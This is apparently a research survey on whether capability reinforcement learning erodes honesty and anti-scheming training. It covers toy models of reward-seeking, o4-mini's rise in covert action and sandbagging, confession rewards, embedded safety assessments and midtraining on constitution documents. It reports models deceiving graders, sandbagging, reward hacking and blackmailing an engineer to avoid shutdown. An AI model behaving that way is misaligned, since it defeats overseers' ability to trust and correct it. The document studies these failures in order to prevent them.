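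Geodesic's version has an ineffective pattern, an aligned pattern and a misaligned pattern. The misaligned pattern matches the aligned one during training but not elsewhere. Three runs with different starting mixtures had indistinguishable training curves, but only the run that began with more of the aligned pattern behaved well outside training. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* suggests that if reward depends so little on motives, developers may be able to influence those motives without making the model worse at its tasks.

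The same equations show how metagaming could survive honesty training that comes after capability RL. One of the researchers behind *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* says the late o3 checkpoint reasoned explicitly about reward even in the environments that anti-scheming training uses. Rewarding honest actions there would strengthen reasoning about reward along with the intended reasoning.

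Geodesic raises a more hopeful possibility in a footnote. A motive that only imitates honesty may occasionally fail during training and lose reward. The sincere motive would then get slightly more reward and could become dominant even if its initial share were small. The example above excludes this by assuming that both patterns always succeed.

Assigning each attempt a single motive may also be wrong. Schoen, in the Apollo Research thread, called the idea that a reasoning trace contains a single reason for an action "fairly fundamentally misguided" for current models. Geodesic suggests that the shares could instead represent competing drives that contribute to the same action. The algebra would still hold, but measuring the shares by sorting traces into categories would be much harder.

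### Why varied tasks might favour reward-seeking

These examples all use fixed rewards, but a real model gets better at its tasks as it trains. *Physics of RL*, a post by a co-author of the anti-scheming experiment, includes this improvement and examines when explicit reasoning about reward should become common. It builds on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, in which a pattern of thought spreads to the extent that the actions it causes help it persist.

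In each training environment, the model reasons about reward in a share *p* of its attempts. Its average reward there is

$$R = p\,s_R + (1-p)\,s_L$$

The reward-seeking skill *s*_R is the model's average reward when it reasons about reward. The local skill *s*_L is its average reward when it relies instead on knowing how to do the particular task. *p*, *s*_R and *s*_L all change during training, and each skill improves faster the more the model uses it. The same kind of derivation as before gives a push towards reward-seeking in one environment of *p*(1 − *p*)(*s*_R − *s*_L), and a push on local skill of (1 − *p*)*s*_L(1 − *s*_L).

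For example, a model might reason about reward in one attempt in a thousand, earning 0.8 when it does and 0.6 when it doesn't. The push towards reward-seeking is then 0.0002, while the push on local skill is 0.24, about 1,200 times as large. In a single environment, the model will probably learn the task well enough to close this gap in reward before reward-seeking becomes common.

If a model trains in many environments and reasoning about reward carries over from each one to all the others, the small pushes toward that reasoning add up. Local skills that don't carry over at all still get only their own push. The two pushes would be equal at about 1,200 environments. Full carry-over for one and none for the other is an extreme assumption, but the same tendency appears in the post's simulations with partial carry-over and varied environments. The rarer reward-seeking is at first, the more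 environments it needs before it overtakes the local skills. Each tenfold drop in its starting share multiplies the required number of environments by roughly the same factor.

The results depend on the assumption that reward-seeking earns more reward, or that the model can quickly become good at it. A commenter on the post objected that reasoning about reward might depend on local skill, since a model that has worked out what the tests check must still write the code. If that reasoning also has a downside, the model would do better to keep improving the local skill. The commenter also pointed out that arithmetic transfers widely too, though it is not reward-seeking.

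Honesty deliberation also transfers widely, as the anti-scheming results showed, but it doesn't earn the model any extra outcome reward on coding tasks. In the terms of *Physics of RL*, it has the reach of reward-seeking but not its advantage in skill.

Nobody has tested the model's main prediction. The rise of metagaming during o3's capability RL is consistent with it, but no comparison run used less varied tasks. The post describes existing large runs as too messy for this test. It proposes finetuning small language models so that reasoning about reward has a known benefit, training them on either one environment or several, and checking whether a weaker starting habit is enough when there are more environments.

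### Four explanations of erosion

These models and the earlier experiments suggest four ways capability RL could have weakened o4-mini's honesty training. More than one could have contributed.

| Explanation | What happens | What it predicts in particular |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Reward ignores whether the model considers honesty, so the habit drifts | Repeated runs end in different places, even if every task has an honest solution |
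| Better-paid shortcuts | Some tasks pay more for covert work | Erosion mostly disappears when developers remove those tasks |
| Displacement | Reasoning about grading takes the place of the spec | Honesty comes to depend on what the model thinks is rewarded |
| Overwriting | Updates for other tasks disturb what honesty training taught | Unrelated abilities suffer too, and training that moves the model less causes less erosion |

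Indifference seems to fit the fact that the model cited the spec less often, by 15.7 percentage points, while covert action rose by only 0.5. But the toy models work in scores, and the matching scale for a rate is log-odds. On that scale, citation fell by 0.83 and covert action rose by 0.99, so the change in behaviour was no smaller than the change in reasoning. It also amounts to 29% of the shift that anti-scheming training had produced, compared with 6% in percentage points. (Both organisations' rates are averages over many tests, so this is a rough conversion.)

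The direction of the change is also hard to explain by indifference. After anti-scheming training, the model cited the spec in 81.5% of evaluation samples. If it cited the spec about as often on coding tasks, the advantage of the more common option should have strengthened the habit. But the model may well have seldom cited the spec while coding, since most programming tasks raise no question of honesty, and then the same effect would have weakened the habit. The public posts do not state how often the model cited the spec on the training tasks.

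Shortcuts that received higher reward than honest work would explain the traces in which the model acknowledged that an action was covert but prioritised the task. Experiments on open models show that training with exploitable rewards can teach this kind of behaviour. However, OpenAI observed very little successful reward hacking in o3's capability run, which is evidence against this explanation if o4-mini's tasks were similar. The 14 cases of sandbagging in 600 samples are also hard to explain this way, because coding tasks reward high scores, and no shortcut on them would directly teach a model to answer questions wrongly on purpose.

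The sandbagging results are the best evidence for displacement, because none of the 14 cases cited the spec and reasoning about grading had become more common. If the model had cited the spec as often in this test as it did overall, whether or not it was sandbagging, the chance of finding no citation in 14 cases would be about one in three million. If it had cited the spec in only a tenth of the test's samples, the chance would be 23%. The argument therefore depends on the citation rate in this test, which the public posts do not state. Even a strong link between sandbagging and not citing the spec could be explained without displacement, since a model that had forgotten the spec through drift or overwriting would show the same link.

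The grader gap in o3 is more specific evidence for displacement, because it shows that capability RL can make a model's honesty depend on its beliefs about reward. However, o3 had no honesty training to displace.

The small size of the erosion is consistent with overwriting, because Shenfeld and colleagues found that RL tends to cause less forgetting than SFT. Random damage would be more likely to produce confusion than deliberate wrong answers, but the tendency to give wrong answers deliberately may have existed before the overwriting. Released o3 already sandbagged in about a tenth of samples on the same test. If released o4-mini had a similar tendency, weakening the training that suppressed it would be enough to bring some of it back. Overwriting alone doesn't explain why reasoning about grading would increase, so it accounts for at most part of the result.

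Displacement has the most specific support, but that support comes mainly from a test that accounts for less than a fifth of the total rise in covert action. The shortcut explanation could still be the main one elsewhere. The most informative experiment would be to run the same capability training with and without the tasks that have no honest solution, because only the shortcut explanation predicts that removing those tasks would prevent most of the rise.

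### Situations the training never visits

A more basic limitation of the toy models is that they describe only tasks that training keeps presenting, whereas erosion concerns situations that capability training may never include. If each situation had its own scores, coding practice would change only the coding scores and leave honesty elsewhere unchanged. If one set of hidden patterns governed every situation, as in Geodesic's model, any change in their shares would carry over completely. A real network lies somewhere between these two cases, but neither toy model can be used to determine where.

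Barzdukas and colleagues built language models in which the carry-over is strong. In one experiment, they used SFT to train a Gemma model on multiple-choice questions labeled A or B. When the model reasoned in English, it answered A questions correctly and refused B questions. When it reasoned in Chinese, it did the reverse. They then applied RL only to B questions and rewarded only the final answer.

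| Result on A questions, which RL never used | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoned in Chinese | 40% | 95% |
| Answered correctly | 55% | 11% |

The reward did not score language, but reasoning in Chinese was the way to succeed on B questions, so the habit spread to A questions, where it led to refusals. The questions under the two labels were of the same kind, so the fall in accuracy on A does not mean that the model had lost the knowledge it needed. A penalty for drifting from the starting model did not prevent the fall. In a simpler version, where the model announced a name instead of choosing a language, accuracy on the untrained label fell to zero in all four models tested, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

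This is close to the mechanism erosion would require, in which an outcome reward on one set of tasks changes how a model reasons, and the new reasoning changes its behaviour elsewhere. But the researchers deliberately created the link between reasoning and behaviour, and they had to revise the language experiment several times before SFT gave a stable mixture. Their work shows that such a transfer can happen but doesn't estimate its strength in a model like o4-mini.

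The modest erosion in o4-mini could mean that coding RL hardly changed how often the model considered honesty while coding, or that it changed this a lot but the change carried over only weakly to the deception tests. In the second case, further training on tasks more like the tests could do much more damage.

Theory may eventually help to separate the two. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) analyses RL with the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical tool for describing how an update on one input changes a network's output on another. Geodesic lists modelling several tasks at once as an open extension of its model. It also proposes a direct experiment in which researchers teach a model a harmless trait on one kind of task, apply RL to a different kind, and test for the trait on the first kind throughout. Measuring the trait on the RL tasks as well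 would show how much of any loss began there and how much carried over.

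## Mixing honesty training into capability training, or repeating it afterwards

Although the cause of erosion is unsettled, developers can try to counter it by giving the model more honesty training during or after capability RL. When Apollo Research reported the o4-mini result, it suggested interweaving safety training with capability training, but called this an open research question. To do this, a developer could put a few honesty tasks into every batch or alternate blocks of honesty training with blocks of capability RL. A simpler option is to leave capability RL unchanged and repeat the honesty training afterwards.

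### What each schedule costs

To mix honesty tasks in throughout, a developer has to run them and their graders for the whole of what may be the longest stage of post-training. The toy models give a rough idea of how many such tasks it would take. Suppose a model either works honestly or acts covertly. A share *m* of all its tasks are honesty tasks, which pay 1 for honest work and 0 for covert action. Among the remaining tasks, a share *f* do the reverse, and the rest pay both equally. If a single tendency governs the model's behaviour on every task, training pushes it towards honesty when

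$$m > (1-m)\,f$$

When *m*, the share of honesty tasks in the mix, is 5%, honesty increases as long as fewer than one capability task in 19 rewards only covert action. The main worry is that the model will learn to tell the two kinds of task apart. It could then be honest on the honesty tasks but covert on the capability tasks, and adding more honesty tasks would not change how it behaves while coding.

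Alternating blocks of honesty and capability training means more stages to set up and test, and the model may lose some coding skill in each honesty block and have to relearn it. In o4-mini, capability training raised the log-odds of covert action by 0.99. If that increase built up evenly, splitting the same training into ten blocks would raise the rate from 0.3% to about 0.33% in each block before honesty training brought it back down. But the increase may have come mostly early or mostly late. The main worry with blocks is that the model's behaviour depends on which kind came last, so a test straight after an honesty block shows the model at its most honest.

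Repeating honesty training at the end is probably the schedule that takes the least compute. According to Hobbhahn, o4-mini's capability training used more than 100 times the compute of its anti-scheming training, so a second round would have added less than 1% to the total. But by then the model may have learned to reason about graders, and it could pass the second round by working out what they reward.

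### OpenAI's test of mixing

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested the mixed schedule at OpenAI. They trained two models from the same starting point with the same compute, one on ordinary RL data and the other with 5% of that data replaced by conversations in which the model was rewarded for what they call beneficial traits.

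The 15 traits include truthfulness and openness to correction. Another, "constraint-honest pragmatism", means pursuing a goal without secretly breaking the rules that make the task legitimate. Anti-scheming training targeted similar rule-breaking. A language model wrote the conversations, which cover 12 domains including health, law and engineering, and the criteria for grading each reply. The researchers steered the model towards hard cases, in which neither refusing nor simply being helpful would be good enough.

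In one test example, a student has lost the data from a lab experiment and has 45 minutes to hand in the report. The baseline model suggested using made-up values labelled as illustrative. The model trained on traits told the student to submit an incomplete report and explain the loss to the teacher, and not to invent numbers.

The researchers compared the two models on 53 evaluations, most of which other people had built for other purposes. The model with trait data did better on 44 of them, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 gains and three losses were statistically significant. Sixteen of the evaluations use data from real production traffic, with identifying details protected. The trait model did better on 14 of those, but its average gain across the 16 was only 3.6 points, which implies an average of about 11.5 points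 on the other 37. Anti-scheming training had also worked less well on conversations that resembled ordinary ChatGPT use.

The gains seem to have come from the new reward rather than the new conversations. Seven of ten representative evaluations improved significantly with the trait reward, but none did when the researchers kept the same conversations and rewarded general helpfulness instead. A developer who added honesty scenarios to capability RL but graded them for helpfulness should therefore expect little benefit.

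### Transfer from health conversations

In another run, the 5% consisted only of health conversations. This model did better than the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, 14 of them significantly, and did significantly worse on one. Its score for avoiding reward hacking on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, and its score for avoiding deception in its reasoning traces rose from 0.595 to 0.663.

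Training on medical advice also improved the model's behaviour in programming considerably. The toy models of erosion could not show how far training in one kind of situation changes behaviour in another. A model that learns good habits from health conversations might also keep them in situations its coding tasks never cover. In the reverse experiment, a model whose trait data left out health and science still improved on health evaluations.

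### How much deception fell

Two of the evaluations, Anti-scheming and Deceptive Tool Use, come from OpenAI and Apollo Research's anti-scheming project. The rate of misaligned behaviour fell from 68.0% to 39.4% on Anti-scheming and from 91.3% to 67.8% on Deceptive Tool Use. These are large drops for 5% of the data, but the trait model still misbehaved in about two-thirds of the tool-use samples.

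Part of the improvement came from refusing more often. Jagadeesh and colleagues also scored both models on only the samples in which neither refused. Higher scores are better.

| Evaluation | Refusals, baseline | Refusals, trait model | Score without refusals, baseline | Score without refusals, trait model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-scheming | 27.3% | 37.4% | 0.549 | 0.551 |
| Deceptive tool use | 14.5% | 30.6% | 0.050 | 0.122 |
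| Deception in reasoning traces | 11.5% | 17.7% | 0.613 | 0.610 |
| Multimodal deception | 8.3% | 15.9% | 0.617 | 0.629 |

The anti-scheming gain almost disappears when refusals are excluded. This is hard to reconcile with the fall of 28.6 percentage points in misaligned behaviour, because refusals rose by only about ten points. The two measures probably count different things.

The researchers argue that refusals do not explain the wider results, since scores improved on 19 of 20 evaluations without them, by 0.110 on average. But seven of the 20 test the trained traits themselves. The average gain is 0.061 on the other 13 and about 0.02 on the four deception tests in the table.

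A refusal can be the right response, as in the warehouse example, but a model that refuses tasks it could have completed honestly is less useful. In everyday chat, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%.

The model trained with the trait data scored at least as well as the baseline on every capability test. It scored 7.1 points higher on a benchmark of realistic software engineering, a surprisingly large gain from replacing training data with conversations about honesty and fairness. The error bars cover variation across the samples in each test, not across repeated training runs, so some of the difference between the two models could be due to chance in training. Chance is a less convincing explanation of the alignment results, because alignment also improved in the separate runs with and without health data.

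A more serious limitation for studying erosion is that neither model began with honesty training that capability RL could erode. The traits are also not a spec for the model to recall and apply. The study shows that RL can teach more honest behaviour alongside capabilities, but not that mixing would preserve honesty reasoning learned earlier. The direct test would be to repeat o4-mini's capability training with 5% of the tasks taken from the anti-scheming environments.

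### What the study means by persistence

The researchers tested whether the benefits persist under hostile prompts and harmful finetuning. They did not test further capability RL, so the persistence claimed in the title does not necessarily extend to every kind of later training.

The researchers also prompted each model to act as a careless medical adviser. Across five health and mental health evaluations, the baseline's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait model's fell less than half as much, from 0.455 to 0.336. A prompt that encouraged careful medical advice helped both models about equally, so the trait model was still responding to instructions. The comparison is fair because both models had received the same amount of RL, but a prompt does not change a model's weights as later training would.

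In the finetuning test, which does change the network, the researchers trained models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice and measured how far their behaviour deteriorated elsewhere. On three general alignment evaluations, the score fell by an average of 0.36 in the comparison model and 0.10 in the trait model. On two health evaluations, where the finetuning aimed directly at worse answers, the falls were 0.33 and 0.26.

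The comparison model, however, had not been through any RL. Jagadeesh and colleagues concede in their shorter post that the test cannot separate the effect of trait training from that of RL in general. A long run of ordinary RL might have made the model equally hard to shift. The test did not include the baseline from the rest of the study, which had the same amount of RL without the trait data.

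Even with that baseline, resistance to finetuning on bad medical advice would be indirect evidence about whether capability training erodes honesty. This finetuning works by imitation, which tends to move a model further from its starting point than RL does, so resisting it is encouraging. But the trait model might still gradually become less honest over months of training on coding tasks, some of which reward covert shortcuts. The researchers could test this by continuing to train both models with ordinary RL, without trait data, and measuring their honesty at intervals.

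### Rewarding an honest confession separately

All three schedules try to make a model behave honestly while it works on a task, so honesty can still cost it task reward. Joglekar and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, changed the reward instead. The method works as follows:

1. The model answers or completes a task as usual, and a grader rewards the result.
2. A further request asks for a confession, a report on whether the model followed its instructions and policies, in letter and in spirit.
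3. A judge rewards the confession only for its honesty. That reward does not change the reward for the task, and admitting to a violation costs nothing.

In the programming problem described earlier, a model has a 10% chance of passing honestly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader. A developer might subtract a penalty from the task reward whenever a judge catches the deception. If the judge catches one attempt in five, honest work has the higher expected reward only if the penalty is more than twice the reward for passing. The model can also increase its reward by learning to deceive in ways the judge misses. If a separate confession is rewarded instead, the model keeps the task reward it got by fooling the grader and gets more reward for admitting it, so covering up the deception would not increase its task reward.

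The researchers tried this on GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI reasoning model, and tested the model for hallucination, failure to follow instructions, scheming and reward hacking. When the model misbehaved in its main answer, it often admitted this in its confession, and its confessions became modestly more honest with training. OpenAI reported that, averaged over tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This figure depends on both how often a model misbehaves and how often it then fails to confess, so a model that misbehaves in 44% of cases and fails to confess a tenth of them would score the same as one that misbehaves in 10% and fails to confess almost half.

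The method depends on the truth being the easiest way to satisfy the judge. The researchers found some support for this, particularly for serious misbehaviour, where admitting it is easier than constructing a consistent lie. However, a model cannot confess a mistake it does not realise it has made, and if it tells the truth because a judge grades its confession, it might not tell the truth when it expects no judge.

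Confessions would also do little to change the main measure in the o4-mini experiment. If capability RL taught a model to use the forbidden personnel files without saying so, the warehouse report would still mislead its readers, and the model would admit using them only when asked. But a developer could ask for confessions during training and, if many came from the same coding tasks, repair those tasks so that they no longer reward cheating. Punishing the model for its confessions would bring back the conflict that the separate reward removes.

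In anti-scheming training, AS3 requires the model to report its own breaches, but the training data contained no cases in which a model misbehaved and was then rewarded for disclosing it. The researchers rewarded the model only for raising the problem before it broke a rule, because earlier work had found that examples of misalignment make further misalignment more likely. A reader suggested keeping the misbehaviour in the model's context but reinforcing only the confession. One of the researchers replied that they had left this out mainly for lack of time. Another reader warned that a model might still learn from the misbehaviour, because it can pick up information from text that training does not directly reinforce.

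### The case for training honesty last

The best evidence for putting honesty training last is the original thirtyfold fall in covert action, which occurred in models that had already gone through capability RL. If honesty training comes last, no later training can weaken it before release, though a customer could still do so by training the model further.

Doing the honesty training this late also makes the result harder to interpret. By the end of o3's capability run, the model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded, and later honesty training might only update that belief. The effect of o3's safety training on metagaming is not reassuring, since metagaming almost vanished in one test and more than doubled in another.

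Repeating the training could make this worse if developers choose each new round in response to a failed test. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) describes how a developer who sees bad behaviour during a run may add training data to overwrite it. Each addition can be reasonable, but together they amount to optimising the model against the developer's own checks. Reasoning traces are especially vulnerable, because repeatedly responding to alarming traces by training on more acceptable ones is hard to distinguish from training directly against the traces. Anti-scheming training includes SFT on selected traces, so a developer who repeated it whenever the traces looked bad would run this risk.

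Some of the people who developed anti-scheming training are sceptical of patching it. Apollo Research concluded that the method, as studied, is insufficient for future models. Bronson Schoen was harsher in replying to readers, and described being "very unenthusiastic about attempts to salvage this particular approach" or to improve it marginally. Schoen considered willingness to take detectable covert actions a very easy part of the scheming problem, and thought the paper showed that current techniques do not solve even that.

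Schoen also opposed adding a rule to the spec each time a model fails in a new way, but expected developers to do it anyway. Together with models' growing awareness of tests, these rules could bring measured misbehaviour down to 0% without fixing its cause. Schoen was no more hopeful about better filtering of the SFT examples, because a trace seldom has a single motive that a filter could accept or reject.

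These objections are strongest against retraining a model that already has hidden goals and acts to protect them. The researchers did not train any of their models to resist anti-scheming training, so their experiments did not test that case. Another short round of honesty training could still be worthwhile for a model that has become only slightly less honest during coding training, since a 0.5-point rise in covert action is a modest problem and retraining takes few resources. However, it is difficult for a developer to tell which kind of model they have.

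### Checks during and after training

A test of the finished model may not settle this, but earlier checkpoints may show the difference while it is still visible. Apollo Research therefore proposes that outside organisations examine the training run itself, at three levels of access:

- In checkpoint evaluations, assessors test saved copies of the model from different points in the run, and ideally read their full reasoning traces.
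- In data inspections, they examine the SFT examples, RL environments, reward models and the model's attempts during training.
- In process reviews, they look at the developer's record of what went wrong during the run and how the developer responded.

Evaluating checkpoints could show when honesty began to erode and whether it was still eroding when the run ended. Inspecting the training data could help estimate the proportion of tasks that a model can complete only by breaking a rule, which has not been published. Reviewing the developer's process could show how many rounds of honesty training it added and which failures prompted them.

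Training data is among a developer's most valuable secrets, so Apollo Research suggests starting with two nearby checkpoints that behave very differently and sharing only the data used between them, or starting with an old run whose methods are less sensitive. The o4-mini experiment would suit a pilot because it has a checkpoint on either side of the capability training and the model is more than a year old. Apollo Research intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it would benefit if they became standard, but developers have little reason of their own to look for problems that do not affect the product.

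OpenAI has moved some way towards this. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier RL run continues. It describes a full safety case, a rigorous argument that a system is acceptably safe, as a goal it has not yet reached. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes keeping models in sandboxes during research, then testing their alignment and monitoring them closely in internal use, with further protections when they are released to outside users. The company's *How we measure alignment* (2026) also lists monitoring during training, simulated deployment and adversarial audits. Simulated deployment is useful here because a model that has learned to recognise ordinary honesty tests may find it harder to recognise a realistic simulation of everyday work.

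OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced pilots with the outside organisations Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce agreed to spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's post-training alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six Apollo staff to work inside OpenAI for four months. Their questions include whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control, and whether the relevant reasoning would be detectable.

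Apollo's access may be too narrow to answer these questions. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo Research's head of research, saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI said that it would provide models, training records, monitoring information, staff support and computing resources. Seeing only one part of training would make the erosion of honesty particularly hard to study, because assessors who saw only the capability RL might not know how honest the model had been before it, and those who saw only the honesty training would miss what came next.

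## Teaching principles before reinforcement learning begins

The remedies described so far add honesty training during or after capability RL. A developer could also teach the principles beforehand, through documents and example conversations, so that the model is already inclined to behave well when RL begins. This could help, because in Geodesic's toy models, when two motives are equally rewarded, the one that is more common at the start comes to dominate during RL.

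Training a model on documents early can change what it learns later. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on generated documents about a spec before finetuning them on examples of good behaviour. Two models with identical finetuning could end up with different values, depending on which spec the documents had discussed. This finding does not establish whether the documents' effect lasts through later training that works against it.

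A practical drawback of early teaching is that changing the documents means repeating every later training stage, which adding a late round of honesty training does not require. The documents themselves add little training. A set of 300 million tokens, about the size used in the two main experiments on this question, would take up 0.3% of one of Olmo 3's midtraining runs.

### Reasons, examples and documents at Anthropic

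In 2025 tests that used fictional scenarios, models from several companies, including Anthropic's Claude 4 family, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe in *Teaching Claude Why* how Anthropic tried to stop this. They concluded that Claude's safety training, which was mostly chat, had not prepared it to act through tools, and that in those situations it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AI characters, many of them from science fiction. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one test when the AI in the story was not named Claude.

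The researchers first trained the model on scenarios much like those in the tests, which are called honeypots and offer an unethical way to reach a goal. Training on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant declining the unethical option reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Misbehaviour fell to about 3% when the transcripts also included the assistant's ethical reasons, and to about 1% with a larger set. Conversations in which the user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice worked equally well with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million. Training on them also improved results on a broader alignment assessment, as the health conversations did in OpenAI's beneficial-trait study.

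These results support the decision in anti-scheming training to keep only examples that reason from the spec. However, the reasons here were part of the reply to the user, because the researchers had turned off the model's separate reasoning trace.

The researchers then taught the principles through synthetic document finetuning. Some documents, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, discussed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should think and behave. Others were stories about AI characters who behave well. Although the stories did not target blackmail, training on a large mixture of both kinds cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

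A model can learn the contents of such a document as facts about someone else. After this training, models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. The difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, a finished product.

### Four starting points followed through RL

To find out whether the gains would last, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a model in Anthropic's small Haiku class:

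1. The baseline received only SFT on general chat and agent data, mostly ordinary uses such as mathematics and coding.
2. The second version received the constitution documents and then the same general SFT.
3. The third received the documents and then high-quality SFT examples focused on harmlessness.
4. The fourth received the documents and then SFT on answering users' questions about its values and beliefs.

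All four versions then went through RL while the researchers tracked their behaviour on the honeypots, on questions about the constitution and on an automated alignment assessment. The improvements from the documents and the better SFT persisted throughout RL. The first two versions differ only in the documents, so comparing them shows what the documents alone contributed.

The baseline improved during RL too, and the researchers concluded that early training and RL work well together. However, RL improved the models' recall of the constitution without improving their answers to open-ended questions about alignment, and the researchers do not know why.

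But the RL used only harmlessness environments, which the researchers chose as the most likely to reduce misalignment. It therefore rewarded the kind of behaviour the documents had taught. In the warehouse example, harmlessness training would presumably reward a model for leaving the personnel files closed and writing to its supervisor, whereas capability RL would not. The experiment shows that early teaching survives RL that rewards the same kind of behaviour, but it did not test the effect of coding RL.

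Because the run had no capability rewards, it also can't rule out that capability training caused Claude 4's blackmail. The researchers take the steady improvement during RL as evidence that it did not.

Anthropic's commercial models provide some indirect evidence. The company has used these methods in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the blackmail tests and similar dilemmas. Those models presumably went through extensive capability RL. But Anthropic improved its RL environments and rewards over the same period, so the results cannot be attributed to the documents alone.

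One of those improvements was to vary the safety environments, most of which had consisted of a harmful request in a plain chat. The researchers added tool descriptions and more elaborate system prompts to some of them without changing the user's request. The model improved somewhat faster on the honeypots, even though the tools were useless for the request. A developer who mixes honesty tasks into capability RL might therefore benefit from making them look like the capability tasks. This would also make it harder for the model to be honest only on the honesty tasks.

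Kutasov and colleagues say they do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it. They also have no systematic evidence about how the methods work at different model sizes, and their tests cover a limited set of scenarios.

### OpenAI's test with reasoning RL

OpenAI tried documents from an earlier study by Tice and colleagues, who had pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters, some of them on extra documents about AI systems behaving well or badly. On questions related to the documents, models trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 41% of the time, compared with 61% for models given extra documents about AI behaving badly and 4% for those given documents about AI behaving well. The differences shrank after supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning but did not disappear.

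That study did not include RL. An early draft reported that good documents protected models against later finetuning on coding and multiple-choice questions, which would have been direct evidence of resistance to erosion. The team then repeated the test with about a hundred times as much data, got a negative result, and revised the paper. O'Brien, a co-author who now works at Geodesic, says the good documents also failed to prevent broad misalignment after finetuning on harmful advice.

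OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a test on a model about the size of o4-mini. After pretraining, one copy trained on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which an AI chooses the good action. A second copy trained on the same number of documents in which the AI chooses the bad action, and a third skipped this stage. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training. They finished with about the same general abilities.

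On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked as expected, with the good-AI copy best and the bad-AI copy worst. The gaps between them were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on questions from a textbook that the documents were not based on.

Results on the seven chat tests were less consistent. The good-AI and bad-AI copies scored about the same on five. The good-AI copy did better on a blackmail scenario but worse on a benchmark that measures concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the copy with no documents on every test.

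The three copies did not differ significantly on average in the agent tests, which included impossible coding tasks and a selection of Apollo Research's covert action environments. The good-AI copy did best on the tests for log falsification and for collusion between AI agents, but worst on one that involves checking a long document.

OpenAI has no good explanation for the odd finding that documents about misbehaving AI can improve a model's behaviour. One hypothesis is that documents about good AI and documents about misbehaving AI both make alignment failures more noticeable to the model, which then learns good habits faster during RL. The documents might also have made the models better at recognising alignment tests, which OpenAI says future work should check. The benefit in chat can't have come mainly from the lesson of the good-AI documents, because documents with the opposite lesson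 helped about as much.

Scores on every chat test except blackmail also rose during RL, even though the RL had no safety component, so capability RL evidently does not make a model worse by every measure. But these copies had no earlier safety training to lose, so they had more room to improve than o4-mini did after anti-scheming training.

One of the original study's authors was more hopeful about the results. Some differences had lasted through as much RL as o4-mini receives, and some of the covert action tests most similar to the documents had improved. The team had also built the dataset in about three days to answer a narrow question, so better documents might do more. But the author agreed that the documents had mostly made ideas about alignment more prominent and done less to give the model a good character.

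### Why the two labs got different results

The two experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter.

| | Kutasov and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Discussion of one constitution for a named character | Many separate scenarios about various AI systems |
| SFT before RL | General data, or examples of good values | Reasoning tasks, no safety data |
| What RL rewarded | Harmlessness | Correct answers |
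| Main tests | Blackmail and similar dilemmas, questions about the constitution | Multiple choice, chat, covert action, impossible coding |
| Gains after RL | Persisted | Persisted mainly on questions close to the documents |

Anthropic's documents gave the model a single set of principles and attached them to Claude, the character it would later play. This might explain the difference, because it could make the principles easier to apply in new situations. The amount of text probably doesn't explain it, since Anthropic's larger document sets were about the size of OpenAI's. Giving reasons probably doesn't either, because OpenAI's documents also explained why the AI had avoided the alternative.

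The change in reward probably matters more for erosion. Harmlessness RL kept rewarding Anthropic's models for using what they had learned, while OpenAI's models had to apply it after a long stretch of training that did not reward it.

However, OpenAI's agent results may not show that RL eroded the documents' effect, because the documents may never have affected behaviour in those tests. OpenAI describes the effect as fading with distance from the documents. Both labs used some form of the blackmail scenario, and documents about good AI helped in both experiments, even after OpenAI's capability RL. The disagreement is therefore narrower than the headline results suggest.

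Training Anthropic's four starting models with OpenAI's reasoning RL would help separate these explanations. If the gains disappeared, the difference in reward would be the likely cause. If they lasted, the documents or the early SFT would be the more likely explanation.

### Principles that a model recites but does not follow

Neither lab tested later training that contradicts the documents. Baines, Bostock and colleagues did so in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (September 2026), using an invented job in which a dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages and can either follow a charter of rules or hire the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then finetuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and minimizing cost led to the same choice.

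When the motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favored the cheapest crew over the charter. A model trained on this version followed the charter only 13% of the time.

The 98% of examples that fit both motives favored neither, which may be why so few conflicting examples had such a large effect. Capability RL could have a similar structure if most tasks allow an honest solution and a few reward only a covert one. The comparison is imperfect because these examples were used in SFT, not RL.

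In conversation, the retrained model could still describe the charter and endorsed it about as often as before, so a developer who asked about its principles would have noticed nothing wrong.

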